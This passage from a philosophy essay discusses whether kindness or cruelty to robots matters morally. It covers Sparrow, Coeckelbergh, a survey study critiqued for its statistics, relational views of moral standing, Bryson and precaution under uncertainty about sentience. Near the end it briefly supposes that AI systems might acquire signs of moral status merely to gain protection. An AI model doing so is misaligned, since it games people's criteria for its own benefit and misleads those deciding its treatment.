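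The comparison with murder is weaker than it looks, because a bungling murderer thinks he might kill someone, while a man who knows his robot dog feels nothing isn't trying to hurt it. He is more like someone who stabs a wax dummy for fun. Sparrow also concedes that this reason explains only why kindness to a robot deserves less praise, but his thesis is that it deserves none.

His other reason is meant to fill that gap. It concerns practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what makes a human life go well, recognizing which ends to pursue in a particular situation, and knowing enough about how the world works to pursue them. Aristotle held that nobody can have any other virtue without it. Kindness means trying to make somebody's life go better, and a person with practical wisdom would know that a robot has no welfare to improve, so patting one is not an exercise of kindness. Vice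 doesn't require practical wisdom, so a person can still be cruel to something that can't suffer.

One of the two exceptions Sparrow allows is for reasonable mistakes. If someone reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog and pulls it out of traffic, she has shown no lack of practical wisdom, so her act might be truly kind. Sparrow says "might" because one could also hold that practical wisdom depends on the facts, including those she couldn't have known. But he thinks engineers are a long way from building robots that people could reasonably mistake for animals for more than a moment.

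The other exception is more common. Someone who winces when a man kicks a robot dog may be responding out of concern for real dogs, which the robot represents, and the wince is then evidence of a kind disposition. This would cover many of the people who felt sorry for Spot. Sparrow doesn't extend the exception to patting, because he finds it hard to see how patting a robot could express affection for real dogs. It is less clear what he should say about a bystander who tells the man with the bat to stop, since she does more than wince but seems to act from the same concern.

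### Coeckelbergh's replies

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, disputes both of Sparrow's reasons in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021). He says that people may well be quicker to condemn than to praise, but it doesn't follow that they ought to be. Perhaps they should praise kindness more, including kindness to robots. This is a fair reply to the observation about how people judge, but it doesn't address Sparrow's point that overlooking a vice has worse consequences than overlooking a virtue.

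Coeckelbergh also argues that vice, like virtue, requires practical knowledge. People who deliberately do wrong must know how to do it and that it is wrong, while those who slide into a bad habit without realizing it may not be vicious. If he is right, ignorance hinders vice as much as virtue. Sparrow could answer that a poisoner has to know about poisons, but that this knowledge is only skill. Practical wisdom includes knowing what is worth doing, and the poisoner evidently doesn't know that.

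The exchange does expose a gap in Sparrow's account. An owner who pats her robot dog may know that it is a machine, in which case she is no more mistaken about the world than the man who tortures his. If his accurate knowledge doesn't clear him of cruelty, it is odd to say that her patting isn't kind because she misunderstands the world. Sparrow would do better to say that kindness has to be for somebody's good, whereas enjoying the thought of suffering is bad even when nobody suffers. That difference would explain the asymmetry with little appeal to practical wisdom.

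Coeckelbergh also replies that a person might practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later, just as pilots learn real skills in simulators, with no illusions about what she is doing. Sparrow can accept this, because he never denies that people might learn kindness from robots. He does deny that the practice is itself kindness. Coeckelbergh suggests that it could be, since the pilot in the simulator really is training. But the pilot is training without flying any passengers, and a person could likewise practise kindness on a robot without being kind to anyone.

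Coeckelbergh is more convincing when he says that Sparrow has brought back questions that virtue ethics was supposed to avoid. Virtue ethics was attractive because it let a critic condemn the abuse of robots without asking about consequences or about what robots are like inside. Sparrow has to ask about both because he insists that real kindness must be able to benefit its recipient. But this requirement applies only to kindness, so his case against cruelty is unaffected.

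### Do people judge asymmetrically?

Sparrow regretted that he had never run an experiment to find out how many people share his intuitions, although his experience at conferences suggested that a fair number do. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues ran one in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They prepared 40 short stories about people and robots, four at each of ten levels of moral permissibility. In one of the morally worst, a man yells at his robot assistant, knocks it down and kicks it out into the rain. In one of the best, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

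Each of 146 adults in the United States read the four stories at a single level. They rated the character of the person in each story on 24 statements about courage, justice, prudence and temperance, and then rated how permissible the behaviour was, all on scales from 1 to 10.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the curve that best described how virtue ratings rose with permissibility ratings. They reasoned that if Sparrow is right, virtue ratings should fall steeply for bad acts and rise only gently for good ones. A cubic curve fitted best, accounting for roughly half of the variation in virtue ratings (adjusted R² of about 0.50 to 0.55). Because they class cubic curves as symmetrical, they concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

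That doesn't follow. Every cubic curve is symmetrical about the point where it stops bending one way and starts bending the other, but that point can lie anywhere. If it lies far from the middle of the scales, the curve can still show much more blame than praise. Wang and colleagues also class quadratic curves as symmetrical, although part of a quadratic curve can rise steeply and then flatten out, which is the shape they drew for Sparrow's hypothesis.

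A simpler check is to compare the virtue ratings with 5.5, the midpoint of the scale. The table averages the 16 virtue scores the researchers report for each level. It pairs the worst level with the best, the second worst with the second best, and so on.

| Levels compared | Average for the worse acts | Distance below 5.5 | Average for the better acts | Distance above 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 3.09 | 2.41 | 7.92 | 2.42 |
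| 2 and 9 | 3.74 | 1.76 | 8.26 | 2.76 |
| 3 and 8 | 4.56 | 0.94 | 7.72 | 2.22 |
| 4 and 7 | 4.71 | 0.79 | 8.01 | 2.51 |
| 5 and 6 | 5.37 | 0.13 | 6.81 | 1.31 |

The very best and very worst acts are almost equally far from the midpoint. In every other pair, the better acts lie further from it than the worse ones, which is the opposite of what Sparrow would expect. But people may not give the midpoint score, 5.5, to someone who is neither good nor bad, and the levels may not be evenly spaced. The averages are rough, since there were only about 15 people at each level. Each person read stories from only one level, so nobody compared a very cruel act with a very kind one.

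The permissibility ratings, on which every fitted curve depends, have a worse problem. Three questions were supposed to measure the same thing, but their reliability was only 0.288, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The wording may be the cause. The questions asked *how* permissible, right or praiseworthy the behaviour was, but the answers ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so some people may not have known which end meant what.

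It is also doubtful that the study measured kindness and cruelty to robots. Some of its statements about character concern whether the person sets challenging goals and understands their own emotions. In several stories, the person's behavior also affects humans. One woman ignores robots' safety warnings until a worker gets hurt, and one man shuts a lift door on a robot that is pushing a baby. Participants could have condemned both people without considering the robots.

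Even a flawless survey couldn't refute the asymmetry thesis, because Sparrow is making a claim about how people ought to judge. If everyone admired the owner who pats her robot dog, he could reply that they had all forgotten that nobody benefits. But a survey could still weaken his case. His argument from suspicion starts from the observation that people condemn vice more quickly than they praise virtue, which might be false when robots are involved. He also says he is writing mainly for readers who share his intuitions, so it matters how many do. A better test would show the same participants a man torturing a robot dog and a woman patting one, with no other people involved, and ask how cruel he is and how kind she is.

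## How these arguments bear on the moral status of robots

Darling's argument and Sparrow's are both indirect, so even if they succeed, nobody owes it to a robot to treat it well.

In the standard legal analysis, which Schröder sets out in *Robots and Rights*, a person's claim to be left alone consists in other people's duty not to interfere with her. The habit argument gives a robot dog no such claim, because its owner's duty is to the people and animals he might later hurt. Legislators could still protect robots, as Darling once proposed, but they would do so for people's sake, much as they protect historic buildings.

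Indirect reasons also depend on facts about people, and those facts can change. Suppose a robot could suffer and a technician runs a test that hurts it. She believes that it feels nothing, takes no pleasure in the test and is gentle with everyone at home. Her behaviour neither spreads nor expresses a vice, so neither Darling nor Sparrow has given her a reason to stop, even though the robot is in pain. Kant's argument about the old dog also gives no reason based on harm to the dog itself. Most people today would say that the man wrongs the dog by shooting it, even if doing so made him kinder.

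### Coeckelbergh's Kantian dog

Coeckelbergh tries to get more out of the indirect approach. He uses the name "Kantian dog" for anything that people should treat well even though, like Kant with real dogs, they don't believe that it counts for its own sake. A robot has what he calls indirect moral standing if at least one of four conditions holds:

1. Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to humans.
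2. Somebody has become attached to the robot and feels for it.
3. The robot takes part in play or work with humans, and it is desirable that this continues.
4. Somebody seriously doubts whether the robot lacks moral standing.

The condition about bad people combines Darling's argument with Sparrow's and adds the judgement of others. The addition seems to be a weakness, because onlookers may share a vice and so not condemn it. Those who laughed when Page kicked Spot evidently thought no worse of him, but the kick could still have shown a vice.

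The arguments from attachment and cooperation cover cases that Darling and Sparrow miss. A nurse who calmly scraps a robot that comforts a patient need not be cruel or become cruel, but she disregards the patient's feelings. The drawback is that the same reasoning applies to a treasured photograph or a blind man's cane. Coeckelbergh accepts that moral standing comes in degrees and that a teddy bear could have some, though a lifelike "Teddy Bear 2.0" would have more. But if even a photograph can have indirect moral standing, then to say that something has it is only to say that somebody has a reason not to damage it.

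The condition about doubt is not clearly indirect. Coeckelbergh points out that people have made terrible mistakes about the moral standing of animals and other humans, so it is wiser to err on the side of caution. He bases this on the doubter's state of mind, and suggests that one user's doubt could be enough, as long as others may challenge it. But if the user's doubt is reasonable, that is because the robot might have moral status, so the reason for caution concerns the robot itself. If the doubt is unreasonable, such as doubt about a toaster, it is hard to see why anyone else should act on it.

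Coeckelbergh also thinks that Sparrow focuses too narrowly on individuals. He follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people learn virtues by taking part in shared practices, and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how habits settle into the body. A child who kicks a robot may have learned to kick at home, at school or at the football club, so the vice belongs partly to those places. This usefully extends Sparrow's account by suggesting who besides the child ought to change. It also makes blame harder to assign, and it still gives nobody a duty to the robot.

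### Virtue and recognition

A critic of the character argument can ask why it should apply to robots and not to cars. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, answer with the theory of social recognition, which holds that people form their sense of who they are partly from how others respond to them. Unlike a car, a social robot appears to treat its owner as a person, and it normally obeys. Its owner can therefore get used to being a master without the wisdom or accountability that people expect of someone in authority.

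Cappuccio and colleagues extend Darling's worry to people who never hit a robot, since an owner might become spoiled simply by being in command. Their argument depends on evidence of an effect on character, and they admit that such evidence is sparse. They also do not argue that robots have rights. They think people should show robots moral consideration, but that the obligations involved need not be owed to the robots.

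They excuse a worker whose job is to kick prototypes because, they say, he has never formed a social relationship with them. That matches common sense about Spot, but it fits badly with the rest of their theory. They hold that habits form below the level of conscious belief, so an owner who mistreats his robot can damage his character even if he knows it is only a machine. It is unclear why the worker's character should be safe just because kicking robots is his job, especially since he kicks them far more often.

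*Sympathy for Dolores* ends with an unsolved problem, which Cappuccio and colleagues call the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing" paradox. Companies design robots to seem like companions but sell them as property. Less lifelike robots would be worse at caring for lonely people, but if owners respected their robots more, they might be unable to part with them.

### Does the relationship come first?

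David Gunkel, who worked with Küster on the study of the Spot and Atlas videos, questions how philosophers usually decide whether something has moral status. They choose a sufficient property, such as sentience, and then check whether the thing has it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, object that nobody can be sure which property matters or which things have it. They also think that people first respond to others as mattering or not, and only afterwards find properties to justify the response.

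On this relational view, a thing's moral standing depends on how people relate to it rather than on what it is like inside. The view goes further than Darling or Sparrow, because it implies that a woman could owe something to the robot that shares her home even if mistreating it would not make her cruel.

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, makes three objections to the relational approach. Its proponents claim to move beyond human-centred ethics, yet they make a robot's moral standing depend entirely on how humans perceive it. The approach also still relies on a robot's properties, since how people relate to a robot depends on how it looks and behaves. Finally, it may grant standing to too many things. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, and if relationships confer standing, the volleyball seems to have some.

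Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to abolish properties. In their view, moral standing depends on how properties appear to people within a relationship, and they suggest that the usual approach is a disguised form of the relational one. They also deny that moral standing is arbitrary, because it is a social fact that no individual can change at will. One castaway's friendship with a volleyball is therefore not enough to give it moral standing.

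The relational view doesn't help when a whole society is wrong about who matters morally. If a society treats some people as tools, their status as tools is a social fact too. Anyone who calls this a mistake has to point to something the society has overlooked, and the obvious candidate is that those people can suffer. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are right that powerful groups have often picked whichever property suited them, but that is a reason to pick a better one. They quote the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who grants that people seldom reason from properties to treatment but maintains that properties still help determine which treatment is appropriate. That seems correct, so although the relational view describes well how people come to care about robots, it is doubtful as an account of when they should.

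Most people who propose a criterion for moral status still look for a property of the robot itself. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 works and found that sentience or consciousness was the criterion invoked most often. It classed only 23 of the works as mainly relational and 5 as mainly virtue ethics. Sentience is an appealing criterion because, if nothing feels good or bad to a robot dog, it is hard to say what its owner could do for its sake, however much he loves it.

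### Robots as tools

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, would prefer that nobody build robots whose moral status is in question. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own" and says that a robot can be a servant without being a person. When she worked on a humanoid robot in the mid-1990s, well-educated colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it, even though it did not function at all.

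Bryson thinks such confusion does harm. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and they may spend them on machines that don't benefit. Organizations may also use machines to escape responsibility. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended caution, treating anything that seems to act intentionally as an agent with rights, but Bryson answers that this kind of generosity also does harm. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson draws the conclusion for designers: "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

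This is sensible advice for a manufacturer, and Flattery reached a similar view from the habit argument. It is less help to someone who already has the robot. If a company ignored Bryson and built a machine that could suffer, its owner would still have to decide how to treat it. Plainer design also would not remove the problem that Darling and Sparrow raise, since viewers felt sorry for Spot even though it had no face and was nobody's companion.

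### Robot rights and human welfare

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, reject robot rights even more firmly, but they dislike Bryson's metaphor, arguing that anyone who talks of enslaving a robot has already implicitly humanized it. They hold that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and in *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics* they add that the debate distracts moral philosophers from the oppressive use of AI against vulnerable groups. In an abstract written with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in We Robot's *Abeba Birhane* (2021), they call for limits on machines instead of rights for them, and say that robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights.

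Sætra replies that it is a mistake to rank ethical questions and expect everyone to work on the top one, and that critics once dismissed environmental ethics in the same way. OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights* leaves such priorities to politics. These replies are only partly convincing, because attention is limited, and a philosopher who spends a year on robot rights is not spending it on software that discriminates against the poor.

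But the objection is about what people should work on, and it could be sound even if torturing a robot is wrong. It also has little force against the indirect arguments, which are about human welfare and human character. Sparrow's case of the two butlers, for example, concerns racism towards people. The disagreement about rights may also be partly about timing. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* of Birhane and van Dijk's paper, there would be no reason to deny rights to a sentient robot if someone eventually built one.

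### If a robot might suffer

Darling's and Sparrow's arguments both concern robots that feel nothing. If there is even a small chance that a robot can suffer, there is also a direct reason not to hurt it. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand, and a man wants to beat the robot for fun. His fun doesn't justify even a slight risk of causing agony. An engineer might be justified in pushing over the same robot if the test prevents accidents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly argues that people may never settle whether AI systems have wellbeing, and that it would be wrong to lower an AI system's wellbeing without producing a benefit that makes up for it.

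This reason does not depend on the indirect arguments from habit and character. It applies to the technician whose test neither spreads nor expresses cruelty, and it would apply to a machine with no face, voice or body. A toy dog with a recorded yelp might bring out real cruelty in its owner even though there is no serious chance that it suffers. A robot's lifelike appearance is central to the two indirect arguments, but it is poor evidence of pain because an engineer can make a machine yelp whether or not it can feel anything.

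How much weight to give a small chance that a robot is sentient depends on how burdensome the precautions are. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that people who assume machines are sentient risk wasting resources on ones that are not. Not torturing a robot is almost no burden, so a slight chance that it can suffer may be enough to rule torture out. A ban on ever switching robots off would be far more burdensome, so it would need much better evidence.

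*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests a tax on AI systems that rises with the uncertainty about their moral status. This would give companies a reason to avoid building systems whose status is doubtful, which is close to what Bryson wants. The paper also warns against laws that reward AI systems for acquiring the apparent signs of moral status, since some might acquire them merely to gain protection. A law that protected robots for whimpering convincingly would have a similar flaw.

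Robots' personhood may be uncertain as well as their sentience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems which reason, plan and reflect on moral questions might be persons, and that if they are, people would seriously wrong them by treating them as merely sentient. It would then not be enough to avoid causing them pain, since someone could presumably also wrong them by deceiving them. This argument hardly affects a simple robot dog, but it could matter for a robot that runs on one of these systems.

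Uncertainty about whether robots can suffer also strengthens the character argument. The sceptic's best reply to Sparrow was that the man who tortures his robot dog knows it doesn't suffer. But a man who beats it while thinking it might suffer is willing to risk causing pain for his own amusement, and that is a cruel attitude even if the robot feels nothing.
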